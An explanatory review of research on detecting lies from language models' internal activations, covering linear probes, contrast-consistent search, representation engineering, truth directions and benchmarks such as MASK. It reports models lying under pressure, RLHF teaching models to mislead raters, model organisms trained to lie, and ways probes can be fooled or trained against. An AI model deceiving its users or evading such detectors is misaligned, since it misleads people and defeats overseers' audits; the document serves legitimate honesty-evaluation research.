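# Detecting lies from a language model's activations as a basis for honesty evaluations

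## What a lie detector for language models would have to show

A lie detector for a language model identifies when the model states something it believes to be false. Since 2022, much of the work on such detectors has used the model's internal computations. Researchers train small classifiers on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and test whether those classifiers separate true statements from false ones, or honest answers from lies. If the approach worked, it would support white-box honesty evaluations, which use the model's internal computations as well as its outputs to test whether it says what it believes. An auditor could then check what a model reports about its own aims, or about facts that nobody can easily verify.

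### Activations and probes

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains the computation with the prompt "New Orleans is in". The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and revises that vector in many stages called layers. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network then transforms each token's vector separately. The model uses the last token's vector at the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. For this prompt, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

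A model's activations are the vectors it computes at each layer for each token. Any information the model uses to choose its next word has to pass through them. If the model's estimate of whether a sentence is true affects what it writes, the activations should therefore contain some trace of that estimate, though the trace may not be simple or easy to find.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model. The most common kind is linear:

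score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the vector of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The constant b shifts this sum, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used a probe of this form in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* and treated its score as the probability that a statement is true.

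Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of thousands, and training had produced w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5. "Paris is the capital of France" produces h = (2.0, 0.5), so w·h + b = 3.0 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2.0, and the score is 0.88. "Lyon is the capital of France" produces h = (0.4, 1.6), which gives 0.6 − 1.6 − 0.5 = −1.5 and a score of 0.18. If true statements in general land far along w and false ones do not, w is called a truth direction in activation space. The probe's only input is h, so it has no access to the prompt. Herrmann and Levinstein compare its task to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

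### Truth, belief and assertion

The term "lie detection" conflates three questions about a model's answer: whether it is false, whether the model believes it is false, and whether the model asserts it anyway. For example, a user might ask for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra.

| The model answers | It believes the capital is Canberra | It believes the capital is Sydney |
|---|---|---|
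| "Canberra" (true) | Honest and correct | A lie that happens to be true |
| "Sydney" (false) | An ordinary lie | An honest mistake |

A fact-checker would flag both answers in the bottom row. A lie detector should flag the ordinary lie and the accidental truth, but not the honest mistake. In practice, a probe trained only on questions the model gets right could be tracking either the model's beliefs or the facts, because the two coincide on those questions. A lie detector should also distinguish asserting a sentence from merely producing it. A model that translates or quotes a false sentence has not lied, although its activations may well register that the sentence is false.

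Papers in this field define lying in slightly different ways. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) requires a statement that differs from the model's belief and an intent that the listener accept it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) drops the intent, but its wording also requires the statement to be false, which would exclude a statement that the model believes is false but that happens to be true. For testing detectors, the most useful definition is that a lie is a statement the model makes while believing it to be false. This is broader than strategic deception, which *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to bring about some outcome. The simpler definition doesn't cover a model that misleads by leaving things out or by carefully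 choosing which true things to say.

None of these definitions covers sincere error, even when it does harm. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics (2026)* used Mistral 7B, a small open model, to compare a hostile model that lies with one that rationalises its hostility. In layers 16 to 21, a probe for deceptive intent flagged the lying model in 96% of cases, the rationalising model in 21% and the honest base model in 33%. The false positives on the honest model show that the probe is imprecise, but one would expect a lie detector to miss a hostile model that means what it says.

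Belief is the hardest of these terms to define. Ren and colleagues define it by behaviour, as the answer a model gives to a factual question when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree. They ask the question three times in neutral wording, add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no, and record "no belief" if the answers conflict. Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation and set four requirements for it to count as belief-like. It should be accurate, coherent (a statement and its negation should not both come out likely) and uniform across subjects, and the model should use it to produce its output. A probe that classifies statements well meets the first requirement but may meet none of the others.

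Smith and colleagues take a third view, that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it predicts what it does. They find beliefs harder to attribute to language models than to animals, because a model's apparent beliefs change easily with context and a model that only converses takes few actions that could contradict its words.

Whether role-play counts as lying depends on the definition. A model told to be a staunch conspiracy theorist will write that the government faked the Moon landing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) count that as a lie because it contradicts the model's "default belief", the stance its ordinary assistant persona takes consistently with no incentive to lie. They argue that the user receives the same false content whatever the cause. Smith and colleagues are less sure. When they told Google's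 Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to talk it out of the idea, and they suspect that the prompt had changed its belief. But when they gave it characters from the MASK test set, asking it to stop role-playing almost always brought back the usual Gemini. An instruction to be someone else may therefore produce a lie, a performance or a new belief, and a researcher who labels all of them "lie" will be testing the detector on mixed data.

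### Why outputs may not be enough

The way language models are trained gives reason to doubt that studying what a model writes, the obvious alternative to probing, is enough. Burns and colleagues pointed out that a model trained to imitate people may reproduce their misconceptions, and that a model rewarded for text that looks true may learn to write falsehoods its raters cannot catch. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can create this kind of reward, because people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely.

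Experiments in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF (2024)* found that the training raised human approval without necessarily raising correctness, and that evaluators accepted more wrong answers as right. *The Polite Liar (2025)* offers the explanation, based more on argument than on experiment, that models learn to sound confident because raters often prefer a confident answer that is slightly wrong to an accurate one that hedges. None of this establishes that the models lie, because a model that has learned to sound right may believe what it writes, disbelieve it, or have nothing like a belief about it, and the text could look the same in each case.

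Tests on outputs are still useful. MASK, the benchmark by Ren and colleagues, compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally. Among ten prominent models of early 2025, the share of cases with a lie ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60), which is good evidence that a test of factual accuracy cannot replace a test of honesty.

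But the method relies on the model being candid when it is not under pressure. Smith and colleagues note that questioning may not reveal a lie that the model maintains whenever it is asked. Economists can pay people for accurate forecasts, but there is no obvious way to pay a model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave its name to the general problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the report. Researchers do have complete access to the model's activations, an advantage they lack with human liars.

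### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each answer a score, where higher here means more likely to be a lie, and flags the answers above some threshold. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies it flags and the share of honest answers it passes. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average. Plain accuracy is misleading when most answers are honest. If 95 of 100 answers are honest, a detector that never flags anything has an accuracy of 0.95 but a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

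AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest answer. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 means a ranking no better than chance, and a value near 0 means a ranking that is almost exactly backwards.

AUROC and balanced accuracy can differ widely. Suppose five lies score 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.40, and five honest answers score 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.20. The lie scores higher in 22 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88. A threshold of 0.65 would catch four lies and flag no honest answers, for a balanced accuracy of 0.90. But an auditor has to choose the threshold beforehand, using other text. If scores ran higher on that text and the auditor chose 0.90, the detector would flag nothing and its balanced accuracy would be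 0.5, though its AUROC would still be 0.88. Cooney and colleagues report a similar gap in practice, with a median AUROC of 0.75 and a median balanced accuracy of 0.52 for one probe on models trained to lie.

A third measure is the share of lies caught at a fixed false-alarm rate, often 1% of honest answers. It matters most where lies are rare. If 100 of 100,000 answers are lies, a detector that catches 90% of lies at a 1% false-alarm rate flags 90 lies and 999 honest answers. Its balanced accuracy is 0.945, but only about one in twelve of the answers it flags is a lie.

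An AUROC near 0 does not prove that a model has hidden or lost the truth. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. One Gemma-2-9B model, trained by reward, answered every rival falsely. A probe trained to read the bit from ally conversations alone had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival conversations. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

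With an ally, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are the same, so a probe trained on those examples could have learned either one. With a rival they are opposites, so a probe that tracks the required answer ranks the examples in reverse. Jayabahu cautions that the second set of probes also had about twice as many examples and that, because the prompt states the bit, they may be reading a retained copy of it. The result also leaves open whether the model believes or uses the information a probe can decode from its activations.

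### Two standards of evidence

How good a detector has to be depends on the claim it is meant to support. Cooney and colleagues at the AI Security Institute distinguish a "weak hope" from a "strong hope".

The weaker standard requires only that the detector be one useful signal among many in an audit, even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying, such as misbehaviour in general. The argument for this standard is that audits aim to prevent harm, whatever the model believes, and that a model could have a bad goal without being aware enough of it to lie about it. Meeting this standard also takes less evidence. One team builds model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known hidden behaviour, and confirms the behaviour by observing what they do. A second team must then find the behaviour with the detector's help, at a tolerable rate of false alarms.

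The stronger standard requires a claim about belief, such as "this model does not believe it has goal G", to have a probability of at least 95%. Cooney and colleagues want such claims because the most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goal across many situations to pursue it without being caught. A single harmful action could be a mistake that will not recur, but evidence that the model also held the goal would give more reason to expect further attempts.

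Some invented figures show the gap between the standards. An auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model believes it has goal G and is lying when it denies this. The detector catches half of such lies and flags 10% of honest denials. If it flags the denial, the auditor's estimate rises to 56%, which easily justifies a closer look. If it doesn't flag the denial, the estimate falls only to 12%. To bring the estimate below 5%, the detector would have to catch more than 81% of such lies at the same false-alarm rate, and it would have to do so on the model under audit, not just on the test set.

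The stronger standard therefore requires a measured rate of missed lies and reasons to think that the rate carries over. Measuring it is circular, a problem Smith and colleagues had also described. To count a model organism's statement as a lie, its makers must show that the model believes the contrary, which is already a form of lie detection. A model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise; it may have come to believe the claim, or have learned the words as a reflex. Its makers can look for evidence of the belief in the reasoning it writes before answering, its behaviour on other tasks, its activations, or the way they trained it. Cooney and colleagues do not regard any of these as sufficient alone. Whichever the makers use, the test set will contain only lies that someone can already detect in some setting, and those may be easier to detect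 than others.

Applying the measured miss rate to a deployed model requires two further assumptions. The first is that the model did not recognise the test and lie more clumsily there than it would elsewhere. The second is that the test challenged the detector at least as much as a leading commercial model's training would, even though the people who build model organisms have far less computing power and data. Cooney and colleagues suggest letting these builders train their models directly against the detector, so that the miss rate is measured on lies shaped to escape it.

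## Classifying true and false statements

Research on lie detection from activations began with the more basic question of whether a model's activations differ at all between true and false statements. In the first experiments, researchers either trained a probe on statements that people had labelled as true or false, or searched for a truth direction without labels.

### Probes trained on labelled statements

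Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, argued that a model needs some internal estimate of a sentence's truth to continue the text well. For example, "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to be followed by an explanation that this is an old misconception, while "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to be followed by text about other planets.

To look for this estimate, they put together 6,084 short statements on cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For the first five topics, they took true statements from tables and made false ones by swapping in a value from another row, which turned "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" into "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". ChatGPT wrote the scientific facts and their opposites, and two people checked them.

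They ran each statement through a model, recorded the activations of one layer, and trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to classify the statements as true or false from those activations. Each time, they trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed by learning which cities belong to which countries. At the best of the five layers they tried, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, two small models from Meta, compared with 50% for chance. When OPT was given a few labelled examples in the prompt and asked for a verdict, its accuracy was 54%. A network of the same design trained on vectors from BERT, an older language model, also reached 54%, which suggests that the wording of the statements did not reveal which ones were true.

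The claim about lying in the paper's title rests on a second test. Azaria and Mitchell gave OPT a true statement, let it write the next sentence, and kept the 245 generated sentences that made a factual claim. Three people checked these on the web and found 49% of them true. Probes trained on the original dataset classified only about 60% correctly, partly because they labelled about 70% of the sentences as true. When the researchers used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to 71% at the best layer, where the threshold moved from 0.5 to 0.88. So the probe's ranking of sentences transferred to the generated sentences better than its original threshold did. GPT-4 got 84% right when asked to mark each sentence true or false.

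The false sentences in this test were errors, and nothing showed that they were lies. OPT had no instruction or incentive to deceive. Azaria and Mitchell attribute such errors to the model writing one word at a time, with no chance to go back. Once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", it may have no good way to finish the sentence. Their probe read the activations only after the sentence was complete, so it may have detected a mistake that the model registered after making it. That would be useful for flagging false output, which was their aim, but it would not show that the model believed otherwise as it wrote.

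### The negation test

A probe that detects truth should also work on sentences containing "not". In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a larger Meta model, and again got good accuracy on held-out topics. They then negated some of the statements, changing "The earth orbits the sun" to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and tested probes from three late layers.

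| Test statements | Training statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | Other topics | 0.81–0.83 |
| Negated scientific facts | Other topics | 0.37–0.41 |
| Negated scientific facts | All topics, plus negated company statements | 0.53–0.60 |
| Company statements | Other topics | 0.72–0.77 |
| Negated company statements | Other topics | 0.43–0.56 |
| Negated company statements | All topics, plus negated scientific facts | 0.57–0.63 |

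A probe that ignored "not" would have scored about 0.18 on the negated facts, so these probes seem to have responded to it only partly. Adding negated statements from another topic helped a little, even though the probes had also trained on the original version of every test sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences but not elsewhere. Later work attributed such failures to a second direction in the activations, along which the true-false difference reverses under negation, so the failures may be fixable.

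Their other objection is harder to answer with better data. To label a training statement, researchers must know whether it is true, so they choose uncontroversial ones. Nearly all the true statements are then also commonly believed, easy to verify online and acceptable to say, so a probe that tracked any of these properties instead of truth would pass the same tests. Adding disputed statements would separate truth from common belief, but nobody can label those with confidence, and wrong labels would reward a probe for following popular opinion. Azaria and Mitchell's dataset includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true.

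Even an accurate probe might not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the tips of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but the uncle believes the opposite and invests accordingly. A probe could likewise extract correct answers from information that the model uses in some other way, or doesn't use at all.

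### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022, Burns and colleagues set out to avoid the need for labels, since people cannot label questions whose answers they don't know. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies instead on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

CCS starts with a yes-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes a contrast pair by adding "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other. It then records the model's activations at the last token of each text. These activations should differ both because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and because one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, CCS normalises the activations by subtracting the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and doing the same for "No".

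A linear probe then converts the normalised activations into two scores. The score p+ is the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p− is the probability that the "No" version is true. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise the average over all pairs of

loss = [p+ − (1 − p−)]² + [min(p+, p−)]²

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two scores add up to 1. The second penalizes low confidence and is zero when at least one score is 0. After training, the probe's output for the question is ½[p+ + (1 − p−)], the average of its two estimates of the probability that "Yes" is correct.

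| p+ | p− | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

With scores of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is small and the probe's answer is "Yes". A probe that gave every text 0.5 would be perfectly consistent, so only the confidence term penalises it. The consistency term heavily penalises a probe that gives every text 0, which the confidence term would not penalise. The confidence term also pushes scores of 0.6 and 0.4 towards 1 and 0 however uncertain the model is, so the scores do not measure how strongly the model believes something.

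The last row of the table shows that swapping the two scores reverses the answer without changing the loss. CCS can therefore separate true answers from false ones without determining which group is which. Burns and colleagues checked both ways of labeling the groups against the test labels and reported the better result, so no result could fall below 50%. They also suggested a way to identify the false group without labels, but did not use it in their evaluation. If CCS puts A and B in different groups, one of them is false, so "A and B" is also false, and the group CCS puts it in is the false one.

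CCS was tested on ten datasets, with tasks including judging the sentiment of reviews, identifying topics and answering questions about a passage. Its accuracy averaged 71.2% over five models. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after calibration to make the two possible answers equally common. A linear probe trained with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS recovered much of the available signal but far from all of it. CCS probes trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets, which suggests that CCS does not merely pick up quirks of one task.

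The test closest to dishonesty placed absurd answers before each question, such as the claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon, in the hope that the model would imitate them and answer wrongly despite knowing better. With UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

Three details weaken this result as evidence that a detector can keep working when a model's words become unreliable. The prefix had little effect on most of the other models. Correct answers in the prefix had a similar effect to wrong ones, so UnifiedQA may have been affected by the unusual text rather than the falsehoods. CCS kept its accuracy only in the encoder, the part of UnifiedQA that reads the input. In the decoder, which writes the answer, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Burns and colleagues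 acknowledged that they had not tested CCS on deliberate lying, because they knew of no suitable test.

### Other features that satisfy the loss

CCS works only if few features other than truth flip between the two halves of a contrast pair. Levinstein and Herrmann applied CCS to LLaMA 30b, pairing each sentence with its negation, and got probes with very low losses (0.003 to 0.013) but accuracies of only 50% to 57%. In two of the three layers, the probes had learned to recognise negation, which also flips within each pair. At the last layer, they gave affirmative sentences an average score of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although only about half of each were true.

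Normalisation should have prevented this. It may have failed partly because the probe behind the published figures has a hidden layer, which can exploit differences between two groups even after their averages have been made equal. But Levinstein and Herrmann report similar results for the other versions they tried. They accept that a better normalisation might hide the grammar, but doubt that it would isolate truth. Common belief, like truth, takes opposite values within a pair whenever most people accept one of the two answers. A probe that tracked common belief could therefore reach zero loss on a popular misconception by giving the wrong answer a score of 1 and the right answer 0.

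Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the problem is general. For any property that a question either has or lacks, there is a probe with zero loss whose "answer" depends only on that property. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" version 1 and the "No" version 0 when the question contains an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. The two scores always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero. The proof shows that such probes exist, but it does not show whether a linear probe could compute these scores from real activations or whether training would find such a probe.

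The same team at Google DeepMind therefore added a distracting word to prompts containing film reviews, "Banana" to half of them and "Shed" to the other half, and ran them through Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The CCS probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to 50%. Many of the probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, instead identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

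This is puzzling at first, because the added word is the same in both halves of a pair. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. A model may represent combinations of features as well as single ones, such as "positive" together with "Banana", and the combination changes when the label does. Subtracting one average for the whole dataset doesn't remove the combination, because it takes a different form in examples with "Banana" than in those with "Shed".

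In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice to the prompts, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Any method that searches for a model's beliefs might likewise find someone else's. To predict what people write, a model needs to represent what many different people think, and each person's beliefs may be about as consistent as the model's own. von Klinski and colleagues later found that many of eight published probes failed on falsehoods a model told while playing a character with false beliefs. However, Farquhar and colleagues point out that the Alice result may have a simpler explanation, since the probe may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the label at the end of the prompt.

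In a third experiment, the prompt did not state Alice's opinion on the test question, but earlier examples showed her giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answer Alice would have given on texts about companies, while the simpler unsupervised methods stayed accurate. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce this effect on three other models, and they found the effect of Alice's stated opinion weaker than in the original study. The Banana and Shed result is the most secure of these findings.

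Probes trained with labels did well throughout Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, so the activations still contained the right answers, but the unlabelled search failed to find them. The special loss used in CCS also seems to contribute little. In Burns and colleagues' tests, CCS scored 71.2%, and a standard statistical method that takes the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most scored 70.1%. Most of CCS's success probably comes from the contrast pairs.

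Laurito and colleagues keep the pairs but change the normalisation. They average the two activations in each pair, which should cancel the differences between "Yes" and "No" and between true and false, and leave what the two texts share. A clustering algorithm then groups similar averages, for instance the "Banana" prompts and the "Shed" prompts, so nobody has to name the distraction in advance. They then normalise the "Yes" and "No" activations separately within each group.

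When random words were added to the prompts, the new normalisation raised the accuracy of CCS on Mistral-7B from 0.53 to 0.77, while a labelled probe scored 0.94. When the prompts included Alice's stated opinion, accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.77. The normalisation made no real difference when the problem was the framing of the question. On a set of tricky claims, CCS scored 0.66 with a plain prompt and 0.76 with a prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith. With the new normalisation, it scored 0.65 and 0.76. The normalisation removes distractions that divide the dataset into groups, but it can't separate what the model believes from what the model attributes to the professor.

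### Truth or recall

Labels solve the search problem, but they don't show what a successful probe has found. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge. A model that strongly links Barack Obama with Chicago may wrongly say he was born there, through much the same internal process that produces its correct answers about him. An answer about an obscure person may be a guess that isn't based on any such link.

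Researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 sentences to complete, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of", built from Wikidata. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how far the probabilities of the next word shifted. If the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, they counted the error as associated with the subject. Otherwise, they counted it as unassociated. LLaMA gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

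The researchers then trained probes on 1,000 correct answers and 1,000 errors of one kind, and tested them on 200 more of each. For LLaMA, the best probe separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.69. For Mistral, the figures were 0.92 and 0.63. Fine-tuning LLaMA to refuse questions that led to errors also worked less well for associated errors. When trained and tested on the same kind of error, it refused 82% of new questions that led to unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that led to associated errors.

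Some of this contrast follows from how Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors, since they classed an error as associated if it depended on the subject as heavily as a typical correct answer does. The AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.69 are also above chance, so the activations carry some information about correctness beyond recall. Even so, the result suggests that the probe in the first experiment may have detected weak associations rather than falsehood. Azaria and Mitchell made most of their false statements by swapping values at random between rows, which usually pairs a subject with something it has no particular link to. A probe that detected weak associations would do well on such statements across topics, but less well on topics that the model's training data covered thinly. Azaria and Mitchell suspected thin coverage was why accuracy was lower on elements and animals than on cities.

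The weak results on associated errors are less of a problem for lie detection than they look, because a model that says Obama was born in Chicago may well believe it. Even a probe that tracked belief perfectly would fail to separate such sincere mistakes from correct answers. If a model recalled the right answer but wrote a different one, it would have recalled the fact without believing what it wrote, but the models in this study had no reason to do that.

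## Testing truth directions by transfer and intervention

Researchers use two kinds of experiment to check whether a probe detects truth or only a feature that accompanies it in the training data. In a transfer test, they train a probe on one kind of statement and apply it to another, ideally one where the accompanying feature no longer matches the truth. If the probe is still accurate, that is evidence that its direction is general. In an intervention, they change the model's activations along the direction as it runs and check whether its output changes, which tests whether the model uses the information. These tests correspond to two of Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements for a belief-like representation: that it be uniform across subjects and that the model use it.

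### Representation engineering

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction that represents honesty and used it to detect lies and to change a model's answers. They took true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's dataset and made two prompts from each, one that first told a chat model to be honest and one that first told it to be dishonest. They cut the statement off after each token in turn and recorded the activations at that point. The two prompts in a pair therefore contain the same part of the statement and differ only in the instruction.

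Next, they subtracted one half's activations from the other's and reversed the sign of every second difference. They then found the first principal component, the direction along which these differences vary most. Without the sign reversal, the differences would all point roughly the same way, and the method would remove what they have in common because it measures variation around an average.

This gives a vector v for each layer. The product v·h is the honesty score of a token with activations h. The lie detector reverses the sign and adds up the scores from the middle 20 layers:

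lie score at a token = −(v₁·h₁ + v₂·h₂ + … + v₂₀·h₂₀)

On held-out examples, the honesty vector distinguished the two instructions with over 90% accuracy. But both halves of each pair contain the same true statement, so the vector may represent the instruction to be dishonest rather than lying.

Zou and colleagues also tried the detector on a few scenarios with an incentive to lie. In one, a student has destroyed the gradebook that recorded their D−, and the teacher asks what grade they got. The model first admitted to the D−, then claimed a B+ when told that the student needed to avoid a bad grade. The detector gave the second answer higher scores, but it also flagged the words "say that I did better" in the first answer, where the model was rejecting the idea of lying. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that this complicates lie detection and left a full evaluation to later work.

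The detector also raises false alarms on text that isn't about lying. A version built for Mistral-7B separated facts from lies that the prompt had requested, but it also flagged fiction, correct code and correct answers to simple reasoning problems. Replacing dollars with an invented currency in a subtraction problem was enough to trigger it. The detector may have been responding to any departure from recalling familiar facts, which would fit Cheang and colleagues' results on recall. Adding fiction to the honest training examples reduced the false alarms on fiction but not on reasoning.

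Zou and colleagues distinguish honesty from truthfulness, which they define as avoiding false statements. A model can make false statements out of ignorance as well as dishonesty. To investigate which caused the models' false answers, they extracted a separate truthfulness direction from Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat models and used it to choose answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

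| How the answer was chosen | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable text | 31.0% | 35.9% | 29.9% |
| The model's own rating of each answer | 32.2% | 50.3% | 59.2% |
| Truthfulness direction, best of three training sets | 58.9% | 54.2% | 69.8% |

Zou and colleagues went further than the evidence in concluding that the low scores in the first row come largely from dishonesty. They reasoned that the models have the information to do better, but the standard test compares the probabilities of ready-made answers, and a misconception may be probable simply because people often repeat it. Asking the largest model to rate the answers closed almost three-quarters of the gap between the first row and the last, so most of what the direction revealed could be learned by asking.

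The intervention results are also mixed. In individual examples, adding the honesty vector to the activations made a lying model answer honestly, and subtracting it made an honest model claim that the world's highest mountain was in the United States. On TruthfulQA, adding a fixed vector raised the 13B model's accuracy from 35.9% to 42.4%. Accuracy reached 54.0% when a new vector was computed for each input from the difference between the model's activations under the instructions "Give a truthful answer" and "Give an untruthful answer". Prompting the model to be more truthful had not helped, so the interventions did more than repeat an instruction. But most of the gain required vectors that change with the input, so the results are only weak evidence for a single honesty direction.

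### The Geometry of Truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied factual truth rather than honesty in *The Geometry of Truth*, using three LLaMA-2 models and simple statements that the models were very likely to understand. Each dataset had a fixed template, such as one that places a city in a country ("The city of [city] is in [country]"), gives the meaning of a Spanish word, or compares two numbers. Other datasets added "not" or joined two statements with "and" or "or".

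They also wanted to separate truth from probability, since a language model's main task is to predict likely text. The correlation between truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B gave the text was 0.85 for the city statements. It was −0.63 for the negated city statements, because "France" is a likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in" but makes the sentence false. They also built a dataset of text that made no factual claims and ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely, so a probe trained on it learns about probability but not truth.

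Marks and Tegmark looked for where models might store whether a statement is true. They gave LLaMA-2-13B two examples labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", copied one activation vector at a time from this run into the first, and measured how far the model's output shifted towards TRUE. Copying had a large effect at three places: the city's name, the end of the statement including its full stop, and the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. They inferred that the activations at the end of the statement store whether it is true, and trained their probes on those activations.

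Their simplest probe uses the difference in means,

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ is the average activation vector of the true statements and μ⁻ that of the false ones. The usual alternative, logistic regression, looks for the weights that best separate the two groups. These can be different directions. Suppose truth adds (1, 0) to the activations, falsehood subtracts it, and the topic adds some varying amount of (1, 1). Logistic regression can separate the groups perfectly with the direction (1, −1), which cancels the topic. The difference in means still points along (1, 0) if topics are balanced. It classifies less cleanly, but adding it to the activations changes only truth, while adding (1, −1) would change the topic too.

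Both kinds of probe transferred well in the larger models. On the 13B and 70B models, probes trained only on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy, which shared topic or wording cannot easily explain. Probes trained on likely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability were negatively correlated, so the models appear to encode something relevant to truth beyond plausibility.

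For the intervention, Marks and Tegmark put a translation statement in a prompt asking for TRUE or FALSE. They added θ to the activations at the end of false statements, or subtracted it for true ones, scaling it so that the probe would treat an average false statement as an average true one. Let D be the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE. For false statements, the normalised indirect effect is

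NIE = (D after intervention − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements)

If D is normally −0.8 for false statements and 0.8 for true ones, an intervention that raises it from −0.8 to 0.4 has an NIE of 1.2/1.6 = 0.75. An NIE of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does real truths. Swapping "true" and "false" in the formula gives the effect for true statements. These are some of the results for LLaMA-2-13B:

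| Training text | Probe | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities | Difference in means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Larger and smaller than | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| Larger and smaller than | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

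The city probes show that classification accuracy is a poor guide to causal effect. Logistic regression and the difference in means classified translations about equally well, but the direction from logistic regression barely changed the model's answers. The gap in causal effect was much smaller on LLaMA-2-70B, where the city directions scored 0.55 and 0.99 with logistic regression and 0.58 and 0.89 with the difference in means.

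The last row of the table is a problem for the inference that a direction must represent truth if intervening with it makes the model relabel false statements as TRUE. The direction learned from likely text classifies truth poorly, yet it had almost as large an effect on false statements as the city direction. It also had a larger effect on them than the direction from number comparisons, which classified the same translations very accurately.

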